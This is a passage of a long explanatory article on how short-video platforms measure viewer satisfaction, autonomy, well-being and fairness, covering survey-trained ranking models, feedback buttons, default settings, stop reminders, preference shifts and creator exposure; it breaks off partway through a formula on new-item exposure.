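In January 2026, Meta published more detail about its model for Facebook Reels, the User True Interest Survey. Each day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers weight the answers to correct for non-response and reduce the five-point scale to yes or no. Using two categories removes some noise but also discards the difference between mild and strong interest.

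Because there were so few survey answers, the team added a small layer on top of the main ranking model instead of building a large new model. The main model already predicted behaviour such as likes and shares. The layer takes those predictions as inputs, along with some new information about the viewer and the video, and estimates the probability of a "yes". In effect, it learns from the survey which combinations of behaviour indicate interest.

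Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to infer interest from behaviour.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all judgements that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of videos marked as matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of true matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than half of the videos that the old rules marked as matches did not interest the viewer. The new model is better, but more than a third of the videos it marks are still not matches, and it misses a third of the true matches. This may be why Meta gives high-scoring videos only a "modest boost". Meta also demotes low-scoring videos and uses the predictions in candidate generation, so that niche videos can reach the ranking stage.

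In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are large effects for a mature recommender. However, the ratings came from the question the model had learned to predict. Their rise is good evidence that the ranking now matches people's interests better, but it doesn't help much in judging whether interest was the right objective.

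### Kuaishou's separate pathway for rare answers

When engineers train one model on both behaviour and survey answers, the answers have almost no influence, because clicks and watch time produce thousands of adjustments to the model for every one that an answer produces. Kuaishou's EASQ system reserves part of the model for survey answers, and training on behaviour cannot overwrite that part.

The system uses a technique called low-rank adaptation. A layer of the main model turns its input x into an output W₀x, where W₀ is a large table of numbers. EASQ adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, B and A:

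output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction contains only 16,000, so training it takes far fewer answers. Of these matrices, training on behaviour changes only W₀ and training on answers changes only A and B, so each task can use what was learned from the other without erasing it. The two tasks also have separate prediction networks above this layer.

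A further step carries the viewers' judgements into the main ranking. Engineers take pairs in which a viewer preferred one video, x⁺, to another, x⁻, according to the questionnaire. They then reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺)/q(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/q(x⁻)) ] )

Here π is the main model's score, q is the questionnaire network's score, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the main model scores x⁺ further above x⁻, relative to the questionnaire network. Only the main model ranks videos for viewers, so the questionnaire network adds no computation when the system serves a feed.

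Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, as they did at Meta. A week is too short to show whether either gain lasted.

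Survey comparisons can be biased even when users are randomly assigned to groups. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that people choose whether to respond, and the change under test can affect that choice. If a new ranking caused unhappy viewers to close the app before the survey appeared, average reported satisfaction would rise without anyone being happier. In the EASQ test, a figure described as the ratio of positive and negative questionnaire feedback rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. If this means that more people gave a definite answer, the respondents in the two groups may have differed slightly. A team should therefore compare response rates before comparing answers, and adjust for any difference.

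### When behaviour supplies the labels

Most training data comes from behaviour, even on platforms that survey their users. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu et al., 2026) uses the term "satisfaction label bias" for the gap between how videos rank by behaviour and how they would rank by true satisfaction. Suppose a viewer watches a prank to the end without reacting, then likes a charity appeal but leaves after five seconds. The prank ranks higher by watch time, but the appeal ranks higher by likes. An ordinary model treats both signals as reliable and learns a compromise between them.

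The Kuaishou team's model instead gives each video a score and a degree of uncertainty, which grows when the signals conflict. Training gives more weight to the pairs of videos with the greatest uncertainty. To check the idea, the team measured label bias against questionnaire answers in three million samples and found that this bias had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's uncertainty. A platform could use this result to decide where to send its limited surveys, since an answer is most useful where behaviour is ambiguous.

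The method can miss viewers' regret. Viewers may watch a compelling video to the end, comment on it and share it, and still wish they had not opened the app. Because all these signals indicate satisfaction, the model would wrongly predict with high confidence that the viewers were satisfied.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DrEM*, address a different source of error. The "behaviour" in these systems is usually a prediction, and errors in the predictions can reverse the order of two videos. The paper estimates the probability of a reversal as

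P(reversal) = Φ( −(zᵢ − zⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the predictions for the two videos on a log-odds scale, σᵢ and σⱼ are the typical errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the predictions differ by 0.5 and each has a typical error of 0.5, the order is wrong about 24% of the time. The training method corrects for this pair by pair.

Correcting these errors raised follows by 1.20% and comments by 1.39% on a system without questionnaires. On EASQ, the gains were 0.46% and 0.18%. Huang and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the questionnaires having already removed some of the noise. Even a perfect prediction of who will comment, however, would not directly measure satisfaction.

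Both papers list time in the app, likes and retention as "user satisfaction metrics" in their live tests, and neither reports survey answers there. Shao and colleagues also checked their rankings against questionnaires offline. Viewers had found the top-ranked video satisfying in 53% of cases, up from 48%. This is better evidence about satisfaction than any of the live figures.

### Checking a survey against behaviour

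Platforms also need to check their surveys, and they usually do so against behaviour. Li and colleagues found that people who tapped "satisfied" watched and interacted with the video more than they usually did, and people who tapped "dissatisfied" did so less. They took this as evidence that the questionnaire was valid. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues tested their survey model against reports and dislikes, because one person rarely answers enough surveys to allow a comparison.

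Agreement of this kind shows that people are not tapping at random, a risk Yu and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not show that the survey corrects the errors in behavioural signals. Suppose watch time misjudges 15 of every 100 videos. A perfect survey would agree with watch time on 85, while a survey that merely reproduced watch time would agree on all 100. A team that chose the survey with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that adds nothing to watch time.

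The comparison of three questions at Meta raises the same problem. Bakhshi and colleagues judged each question by whether it helped predict who would use the platform the next day. Without any survey, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83.0%, while adding the question about interest raised it to 78.2% and adding "worth your time" did not change it. They conclude that the question about returning is the most useful, and it clearly is for predicting retention.

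Answers to the "worth your time" question did not predict retention. People return to things they consider a waste of time, so this is not a defect for a team that wants to know whether time was well spent. But random answers would also have failed to predict retention, so the result does not prove that the question works. According to the paper, a next-day measure and a 14-day experiment do not establish longer-run value for users.

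Better checks would use evidence from outside the log. A team could ask some viewers about the same video again the next day and see whether their answers change. It could also interview people about ratings that contradict their behaviour, or include videos with misleading titles in the survey and test whether viewers give them low scores.

### Why well-being cannot be a ranking score

Someone may watch an hour of football clips that match her interests and still feel that the hour was wasted. On another evening, she may find each video worth her time but lose sleep because she watched so many. Her well-being over the next six months will also depend on her job, health and friends. Asking whether the videos interested her therefore cannot measure whether she thought her time was well spent, and neither question can measure her well-being.

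Writers on conversational AI have described the same gap. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) divides well-being into thinking and learning, relationships, emotional health, and identity and agency, and argues that ratings of a single interaction miss slow changes in all four. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people become used to improvements, so a series of pleasant moments may leave no lasting gain. It also describes the problem of credit assignment, in which a training system cannot tell which of its many earlier actions caused a result that appears weeks later.

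A rough calculation shows how severe this problem is for video. Suppose a better ranking raises well-being over six months by 0.03 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would see about 18,000 over that period. If each contributed equally, one video's effect would be less than two millionths of a standard deviation, and an experiment on a single video would need trillions of participants to detect it. Platforms can therefore compare the effects of whole rankings on well-being, but they cannot label individual videos as good or bad for well-being the way they label them as satisfying.

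### How many people a well-being test needs

An experiment that compares the average well-being of two equal groups needs, in each group,

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

people, where d is the effect to be detected, in standard deviations. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report an effect in 5% of experiments where there was none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.03 this gives

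n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400

On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be 0.06 points, equivalent to six people in every hundred moving up one point. That benefit is small per person but could matter across a billion viewers. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take only about 1,570 people per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

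At a 2% response rate, getting 17,400 answers per group would mean inviting 870,000 people per group, and more if some drop out before the final survey. Surveying everyone at the start as well, and adjusting for those first answers, would reduce the number needed by about half, to 8,900 per group, if people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7. Paying participants would raise the response rate, which is one reason these surveys are expensive.

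Bias is a greater danger than too small a sample. In the life-satisfaction survey described earlier, correcting for non-response lowered the average by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (scoring the five answers from 5 down to 1), which is more than 20 times the effect in this example. Most of the bias cancels out when it affects both groups equally, but if it differed between them by one-twentieth of its size, the difference would look like a real improvement.

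The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative social media rankings and found no change in well-being. To interpret a result like this, readers need to know the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.

### Which measures suit ranking and which suit evaluation

A measure used for ranking must assess individual videos and yield results soon enough to train a model. Evaluation can rely on evidence that takes longer to collect and covers a person's whole experience.

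| Measure | Use in ranking | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate question about one video | Yes, through a satisfaction model | Yes, with adjustment for non-response |
| Survey about bad experiences | Yes, to demote videos | Yes, as a guardrail metric |
| Question about regret, asked the next day | Only if viewers can identify the video | Yes, especially for the length of visits |
| Well-being scale repeated over months | No | Yes, in long experiments with large groups |

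Reports of bad experiences are the easiest to use. TikTok's suitability survey lets viewers say that a video was sexual, hateful, violent, disgusting or spam, among other objections. The model predicts the probability of each answer, and the scoring formula combines these predictions with those for likes and follows in a weighted sum. After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

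Surveys that ask viewers about harm are important because few people look for a report button. But these surveys detect only the harms that viewers notice, so they miss cases such as a viewer believing a false medical claim.

Regret is closer to reflective preference. Goodrow cited viewers' regret as a reason YouTube moved beyond watch time, and Anderson and colleagues propose reduced regret as a measure of long-term benefit for AI assistants. A platform could ask, "Looking back at yesterday, would you rather have watched less, more or about the same?" The answer concerns the whole visit rather than any one video. If the viewer enjoyed every video but stayed too long, reordering the videos may not help, but changing autoplay or offering a reminder to stop might. A platform can also train a ranking model on regret about specific videos, although few viewers will remember enough to report it.

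Well-being scales belong in evaluation, where a team can also use them to test the faster measures. The team could train one ranking on interest and another on "worth your time", assign viewers to them at random, and compare the two groups' well-being after six months. If the second group had higher well-being, the team would have a reason, independent of clicks, watch time and retention, to prefer the "worth your time" question. It would have to repeat the comparison occasionally, because a survey question can become less reliable once a ranking depends on it.

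## Giving viewers control, and measuring autonomy

A viewer can rate every video highly and still have little say over what she watches or when she stops. Satisfaction surveys would not detect this, so autonomy needs separate measures. Viewers need at least four abilities to direct their viewing by aims they endorse, and a platform can support some of these abilities while undermining others.

| Part of autonomy | Candidate measure | How the measure can fail |
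|---|---|---|
| Steering the feed | How far recommendations move after a viewer asks for a change | A test account may succeed with a control that real viewers never find |
| Stopping | The gap between the time viewers wanted to spend and the time they spent | The gap also closes if viewers give up and raise their estimates |
| Understanding why a video appears | Whether viewers can predict how an action will change their feed | Viewers may understand a feed perfectly and be unable to change it |
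| Keeping one's tastes from being shifted to suit the platform | The change in a viewer's tastes compared with a group on a different ranking | A welcome new interest looks the same as an unwelcome one |

Asking viewers how much control they feel is easier than any of these. But Stray and colleagues noted that even controls with random effects can please viewers, so a platform that reports how much control viewers feel should also report whether the feed responded to their choices.

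### Feedback buttons

Most platforms let viewers reject a video with a button such as "not interested" or "don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, with one group's button sending nothing. Mozilla then measured how often later recommendations resembled the rejected video.

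Compared with sending no feedback, choosing "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Disliking a video prevented 12%, and choosing "not interested" prevented 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts instead of volunteers in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

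The figures of 11% and 88% don't contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had little other history to outweigh it. Mozilla's volunteers used the button during ordinary viewing. A control may work for someone who repeatedly rejects a topic but do very little for someone who presses it once, so an audit should test both kinds of use.

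Both sets of figures are out of date because YouTube has since changed how it finds candidate videos and removed the dislike button from Shorts. An auditor could repeat either experiment on the current system.

Viewers may not use a control even when it works. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the safety reports that platforms file in Europe with internal documents released in American lawsuits. In one of the internal documents, Meta reported that 0.029% of users, or about three in every 10,000, had used Instagram's "Not Interested" feature between November 2023 and April 2024.

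Such a low figure could mean that viewers are content, that they cannot find the button, or that they tried it and noticed no difference. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that "not interested" existed. Among those who did know, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. On YouTube, at least, much of the disuse was because people did not know about the button.

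A platform can test these explanations with an experiment. It could show a larger button to a random group of viewers and ask everyone whether they had recently wanted to get rid of something in their feed. If the larger button raised use and lowered complaints, contentment did not explain the earlier lack of use. If use rose but complaints stayed the same, the ranking system was probably not responding properly when viewers pressed the button.

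### Defaults against opt-in

The same court documents show how much difference it makes whether a tool is on by default. Chapman and Steinberg took most of the figures below from reports by the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. The companies being sued say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

| Tool | Starting position | Share of users who had it on |
|---|---|---|
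| TikTok daily time-limit reminder | On | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Off | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram break reminder (teenagers) | Off | 0.4% |
| Instagram parental supervision (US youth) | Off | 0.38% |

The TikTok figures cover all users between January 2024 and January 2025. Low demand cannot easily explain the gap between the first row and the next two. In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools for managing their time, depending on the expert report. In a nine-country survey by Meta, 38% of Instagram users felt they had spent more time on the app than they wanted.

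Lack of awareness only partly explains the low use. TikTok found that 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools, so if 1.5% had breaks turned on, at most about 4% of those who knew about the tools were using this one. One expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Before launch, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its break reminder.

High adoption of a default is weak evidence of autonomy too. People who leave an optional tool off out of inertia will also leave a default tool on, and many of the people in the first row may never have thought about the time limit. The first time an adult opens the app, it could instead ask whether they want a daily limit and give the two answers equal prominence. The resulting adoption rate would be better evidence of what people want than the rate under either kind of default.

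Adoption also doesn't show that a tool has any effect. An internal TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that suggest taking a break. TikTok's managers had also set a guardrail metric that let the screen-time tools reduce time in the app by no more than 5% for groups such as minors and excessive users. A team can meet a limit like this by building a tool that hardly works. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok, 5% is 12 minutes.

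The case for protective defaults is stronger for teenagers, because they are less able to regulate their own use. A settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general would make daily and night-time limits part of the normal experience for users under 18. But it would leave the algorithmic feed on and only require Meta to remind these users four times a year that a chronological feed is available. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* criticises this reliance on another optional setting. It adds that the same option has existed in the European Union for years without measurable evidence that young people became more satisfied or better off.

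### Requests in plain language

A "not interested" button lets a viewer refuse a video but gives her no way to say what she would prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a method that turns a typed request into a change in the ranking. A viewer might write, "Show me thoughtful history videos, even though I don't usually watch them." The system treats the request as one more term in the scoring formula:

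score(u, v, r) = base(u, v) + w × match(u, v, r)

Here base(u, v) is the ordinary score of video v for viewer u, r is the request, and match(u, v, r) estimates how satisfied the viewer would be with the video given that request. The weight w determines how much the request counts relative to what the system has inferred from behaviour.

A large language model could judge each match directly, but a catalogue of a billion videos would require a billion judgements for every request. Carroll and colleagues instead train a smaller system to imitate the language model:

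match(u, v, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(v)

The function g turns each video into a list of numbers, which the platform can compute in advance. When a request arrives, the function f turns it into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so each request needs only one language model computation. To train the system, the team had one model write requests in ten categories, such as passing moods and long-term aspirations, and another score how well films matched them. This produced 220,000 examples.

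The calculation takes little compute, so it can run during candidate generation, where a request can bring in videos the system would not otherwise have considered.

In practice, the two scores had very different distributions, so the team combined each film's positions in the two rankings instead. Suppose a history documentary is 60th by predicted engagement and 2nd by match to the request, while a celebrity clip is 1st and 80th. The lower total wins:

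documentary: 60 + 2w

celebrity clip: 1 + 80w

With w = 1, the documentary wins by 62 to 81. With w = 0.5, the clip wins by 41 to 61. The winner changes at about w = 0.76. Two platforms could therefore offer the same text box, but on one of them a request would have almost no effect. Anyone judging such a feature needs to know the weight or measure how much a request changes the feed.

Carroll and colleagues measured this with a "reachability" test. They picked two people at random from a database of film ratings and tested how closely the first person's recommendations could resemble the second's. An AI agent played the first person, writing requests and revising them up to three times. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the distance. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for people with similar tastes and by up to 45% for people with very different ones.

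The test measures how well a control can work at best, because the agent had an exact target feed and could compare its results with it. Most viewers have only a rough idea of the feed they want.

The team therefore also ran a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes finding films with filters alone and eight with filters and requests, in varying order. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with requests as easier to control (5.4 against 4.4) and much better for expressing what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2). They were also more satisfied with its recommendations (5.7 against 4.9), 5% of which were films they had already seen, compared with 15% for filters alone.

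Participants marked 16% of films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The abstract describes this as control "without reducing engagement", but a half-hour session with 19 film enthusiasts cannot rule out a moderate loss. Choosing a film for the evening is also a deliberate task, whereas someone who opens a video app out of boredom may have no request to type. The study tested only one weight for requests, so it does not show how the results would change if a platform gave them less influence.

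### Ranking by values the viewer picks

Some viewers may find it easier to choose from a list than to write a request. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a list from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, which include caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

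A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores.

Suppose a viewer sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5. A post about hospital volunteers that scores 5 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 5 points. A post about a celebrity giving away sports cars, with 3 for caring and 6 for wealth, gets 0.

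The team checked the model's scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's average distance from the consensus was 0.95 points, slightly less than the 1.07 for an individual human rater. One limitation is that the scale gives 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A viewer who turns up tolerance will see more posts that support it, but the system will treat intolerant posts the same as unrelated ones.

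In the first experiment, 141 users of X completed a questionnaire about their values. Each person then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and was asked which contained more of that value. People chose correctly in 76% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy ranged from 100% for preservation of nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

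A second experiment gave 250 people sliders for the values. Feeds became harder to recognise as people adjusted more values at once, although the effect then levelled off. This is a practical reason to offer a few sliders at a time, even if the system can handle 19.

The resulting feeds differed greatly from X's ranking. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, this means only about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order. However, the system was rearranging posts that X had already selected for engagement.

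These experiments show that people can recognise the values they asked for in a feed, which is necessary for steering, but not that they prefer using such a feed over time. A person may care deeply about tradition but not want to see more of it on a Friday night, which is a reason to let viewers set the sliders directly instead of deriving the settings from a questionnaire.

### Understanding why a video appears

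Platforms often explain a recommendation with a line such as "because you watched" followed by a video's title. Even if true, this may explain little, because a scoring formula can add up dozens of predictions. Asking viewers whether an explanation was helpful would not solve the problem, because they may find a simple false explanation more satisfying than a complicated true one.

Without good explanations of how recommendations work, people make up their own. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe research on these "folk theories", including the case of users who try to crowd out a kind of post they dislike by liking other things. A viewer with a wrong theory may put a lot of effort into steering their recommendations without improving them.

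A better test is whether viewers can predict how their choices will change the feed. The recognition task could be adapted so that viewers see two possible versions of tomorrow's feed and say which would follow from pressing "not interested" today. If they do no better than chance, the explanation has failed, even if they like it. One weakness of this test is that viewers who have learned that the button does nothing would get every answer right, so a platform should report the score together with a measure of how much the feed changes.

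### Being able to stop

Autoplay starts the next video without waiting for the viewer to choose it. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports from court documents that when YouTube introduced autoplay as a default in 2015, watch time rose by 8% on desktop and by 4% overall. Executives called it the most impactful launch in the company's history. Autoplay's share of watch time reportedly doubled at night.

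Schaffner and colleagues found that turning off autoplay reduced both daily watching and session length in an experiment with 76 American Netflix users (*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, 2025). This is good evidence that autoplay extends viewing, though the reduction alone cannot show whether users wanted the viewing time they lost.

In 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The switch to turn it back on was prominent and easy to understand, and Chapman and Steinberg note that this may have undermined the change. But a designer concerned with autonomy should want controls that people can find and understand. The objection is stronger if a platform makes features that extend viewing easier to turn on than features that limit it. An auditor could check this by counting the taps needed to turn on each kind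 of feature.

YouTube also shows break and bedtime reminders to users under 18 by default. In an internal discussion of its goals for 2025, staff wrote that they did not know whether the reminders worked and "haven't looked too deeply".

In *Can't Stop*, independent researchers Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested similar reminders with 104 Android users in the United States and Britain for a week. When someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a break, the researchers' app randomly chose one of three interventions. The first was a pop-up that suggested a break, which the user could dismiss. Over three and a half minutes, the second made the phone vibrate more often and more strongly, while the third slowly covered the screen with dark spots.

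| | Pop-up | Vibration | Dark spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the user stopped | 7 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Average rating by users (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Stopping time beyond which ratings were clearly lower | 62 seconds | 66 seconds | 163 seconds |

The rating combined answers to five questions, including how much control people felt they had and how much they resented the interruption. The abrupt pop-up stopped people soonest and had the highest average rating, even though many designers have favoured gentle friction because they expect people to resent abrupt interruptions. The pop-up stopped people with low self-control sooner than vibration did, but the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control.

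Ratings of the dark spots stayed steady longest among people who kept scrolling. But 90% of the 3,000 spots appeared in the final 30 seconds, so someone who stopped after a minute had seen fewer than 300. The ratings may have stayed steady because there was still little to object to.

The study had no group without an intervention, so it cannot show how soon people would have stopped anyway. Users rated an intervention only after they had stopped, so the ratings exclude the times they ignored it. The median break before the next recorded session was 3.4 hours, but the app recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes, so someone who left and came back for ten minutes would appear to have stayed away.

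Reminders arrive when the viewer is already absorbed. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tried to help people act on their intentions from the start of a visit. They first surveyed 606 American YouTube users, of whom 40% were trying to take more control of their time there. Of the changes people wanted to make, 51% involved what they watched and 37% involved cutting down, so a tool that only limits time would miss the more common aim.

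The team then built three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos. Explore opened with recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened with a search box and had no autoplay or related videos. Switch let people move between the two. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube use tried each version for a week, and the app asked them after visits how much in control they had felt.

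| Median | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app during the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People felt more in control with Focus than with Explore, but they spent more time in Focus. Shorter viewing time is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, even for people who often want to watch less. Many participants used Switch to start with a search and then turn on recommendations related to what they had found. A platform could offer the same sequence by hiding the homepage feed until the viewer asks for it.

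The comparison favoured Focus and Switch in some respects. The team designed Explore to distract people, and its recommendations were not personalised, so it was probably less appealing than YouTube. Everyone used Switch last, when they knew the app best, and its higher score than Focus for how much control people felt they had could be due to chance. One participant said of the switch, "Even if you don't use it, having the option is always good." Having the option may be a real benefit, but it could also lead people to rate a control highly even if the control had no effect.

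### When the feed changes the viewer

All the measures so far take a viewer's preferences as given, but a recommender can change them. Suppose that in January a viewer would rate a typical documentary 8 out of 10 and a typical prank video 5. The platform has far more prank videos and shows her mostly those. By July she has grown used to prank videos and rates them 8, while documentaries now bore her and she rates them 4.

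A viewer's satisfaction with her feed has risen from 5 to 8 since January because her tastes have changed, although the videos are no better. With her January tastes, she would still rate the feed 5, and she would have rated documentaries 8 from the start. A survey in July would show only that she was happy. Even in a randomised experiment, the rise would look like an improvement unless the experiment also measured what people liked.

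If engineers train a system to maximise engagement over months, and some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, the system can raise total engagement by moving people towards the easier tastes, even if nobody intends this. A company's deliberate strategy can also favour such tastes. A YouTube planning document from 2019, which Chapman and Steinberg quote, proposed to find interests that "drive frequent, regular usage" and introduce more users to them. The document shows that the company considered interests according to how often they would bring people back, but it does not show that anyone's tastes changed.

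Carroll, the lead author of the work on plain-language requests, had earlier proposed a safeguard with Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Engineers first train a model on past data to predict how people's preferences develop under different recommendations. Before launching a new recommender, they use the model to estimate how it would change its users. They then compare those changes with a set of "safe" ones, such as the changes that would have happened without the system's interference, and penalise the difference. In simplified form, the recommender maximises

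predicted engagement − λ × D(predicted preferences, safe preferences)

where D measures the distance between the two sets of preferences and λ determines how heavily that distance counts. In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement alone manipulated the simulated users' preferences. Recommenders with the penalty avoided doing so and still produced engagement.

Applying this to real people would be much harder. The model infers preferences from behaviour, so it can mistake a habit for a taste. The safe baseline is also uncertain, since few viewers today formed their tastes without a recommender. Every few months, as a partial test, a platform could offer the same small, random selection of videos to people on the new ranking and to a holdout group on the old one. If the two groups began to choose differently, the new ranking would have changed what people pick. The test would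 not detect the influence that both rankings share.

There is also an objection in principle to penalizing distance, which is that people often want their tastes to change. If a recommendation leads someone to discover and love opera, their tastes have shifted a lot, and the penalty would discourage that shift as much as the drift towards pranks. The size of the change can't distinguish the two, so the system has to take the viewer's own opinion into account.

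A platform could ask the viewer in both January and July, because neither answer is enough alone. By July the feed has changed the person answering, while in January someone who has never heard an opera cannot request a taste for it. In January the platform would ask which interests she hoped to develop. Many people have an answer to this. In the SwitchTube survey, 28% of the desired changes were to watch more of some kind of video, most often educational. In July it would show her how her viewing had changed and ask whether she was glad. The penalty could then apply only to changes she had neither sought beforehand nor endorsed afterwards.

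## Defining fairness for creators and viewers

A platform can assess satisfaction and autonomy one viewer at a time, but assessing fairness requires comparing people. A fairness aim therefore has to state whom the platform is comparing and what each of them should receive.

| Fair to whom? | In what? | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Exposure | Attention received, relative to how much viewers value the videos |
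| Viewers | Quality of recommendations | Share of satisfied viewers in each language or group |
| Sensitive groups, such as those defined by race or sexuality | Treatment by the ranking model | How often the model ranks a video too low, by group |

A platform can do well on one row and badly on another. It could give male and female creators equal exposure while recommending poor videos to Welsh speakers. It could also promote newcomers by taking exposure away from a long-established channel that serves a small minority.

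### Equal quality for small groups of viewers

Suppose 95% of viewers use a platform's main language and 5% use another. A new ranking raises the share of satisfied viewers from 70% to 72% in the main language but cuts it from 60% to 40% in the other. The overall share rises from 69.5% to 70.4%, so a team that checked only the average would launch the change.

Reporting each group separately would reveal the problem if enough people answer. At Kuaishou's rate of fewer than one survey answer per 10,000 views, a language with a million views a day would yield fewer than 100 answers a day, and the margin of error on its satisfaction rate would be about ten percentage points. The team would need to survey small groups more often or combine several weeks of answers.

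Small groups can also lose the creators they depend on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes an example with two large groups of viewers, one small group and three creators. Ranking by relevance gives a broadly popular creator 200 of every 210 views and a niche creator, whom the small group values most, the other 10. A third creator, whose videos nobody likes, gets none. If the niche creator stops making videos, the small group is left with videos made for other people.

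A guaranteed minimum number of views would keep the niche creator on the platform, but it would also force the third creator's videos on viewers. A better rule would apply the minimum only to videos that at least one group values.

### Why popular videos keep their lead

A ranking model learns from past viewing, which a new video lacks. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that models at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, tended to underestimate engagement with new items and overestimate it for old ones. Past engagement predicts future engagement so well that the models relied on it too heavily. Low predictions then reduced new items' exposure, which left even less data to correct the error.

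Platforms try to break this loop by giving each upload a trial audience. *After One-Click Video* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a video is shown to about 100 viewers, then to about 500 if it does better than similar videos.

A trial with only 100 viewers depends heavily on luck. If 5% of viewers like an average video and 6% would like a newcomer's, there is a 44% chance that the newcomer's video gets five likes or fewer in the trial and is not shown more widely. With 2,000 trial viewers, the chance of it failing to beat the 5% average would be about 3%, but every upload, good or bad, would use twenty times as much exposure. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models another problem, in which newcomers who expect little early exposure put in less effort, so the platform rates them as low quality and tests them even less.

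Helping new videos is not the same as helping new creators. Pinterest decides which new items to try by combining an initial estimate with the responses so far:

estimate = (αN + e) / (N + n)

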